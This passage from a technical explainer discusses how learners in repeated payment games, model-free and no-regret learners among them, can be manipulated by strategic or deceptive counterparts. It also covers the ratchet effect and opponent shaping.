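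This plan would no longer work over three rounds, because the same buyer would gain 105 by accepting 61 every time but 122 by refusing once and then paying an average of 35. The general proof avoids the problem by having the leader use what it has learned only in the last round, which leaves followers little reason to lie earlier. It therefore guarantees some gain, but the gain may be tiny when spread over many rounds. Albert and colleagues also describe games with a substantial gain, and in their simulations a leader does well by learning for the first few rounds and then exploiting what it knows.

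All of these replies, including the delay, depend on the leader sticking to a plan that the follower knows about. A leader that can't bind itself will be tempted to use new information as soon as it gets it. Economists call the result the "ratchet effect". For example, a worker will work more slowly if they expect a good month to raise next month's target.

### How much model-free learning avoids

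A model-free learner never infers a reward, so it can't infer a false one. A deceptive counterpart can still manipulate it, because the counterpart's responses determine what the learner earns. If the counterpart refuses every payment below 0.6, the learner's average earnings for those payments are zero and it settles on 0.6, just as the reward learner did.

Its averages are correct, and so are the forecasts of a learner that predicts responses, because 0.6 is the lowest payment the counterpart will accept as long as it keeps up the pretence. The reward learner also holds a false belief, which can mislead it in a new task where the counterpart has no reason to pretend. The model-free learner avoids that mistake only because it makes no prediction for the new task.

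Counterparts that learn cause a similar problem. In the failed halving search, a model-free learner would have recorded earnings of 0.94 per round at a payment of 0.0625 and credited that payment with responses that the earlier payments of 0.5 had produced. If it kept paying 0.0625, the counterpart would switch to A after another 100 rounds and the earnings would fall to zero. The learner would then abandon that payment without understanding why the earnings fell. Opponent shaping addresses this by learning over whole sequences of rounds, which takes far more experience.

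A counterpart can also steer a no-regret learner. Deng and colleagues' result applies to either side, so a counterpart that knows the learner's reward can do almost as well as if it had committed first. In the payment example, it could refuse everything below 0.99, and a learner that chooses offers by their average payoff would eventually pay 0.99, since earning 0.01 is better than earning nothing. The learner could protect itself by refusing ever to pay more than 0.5, for example. But to choose a sensible limit, it needs some idea of what the counterpart would really accept, which means estimating the counterpart's reward.
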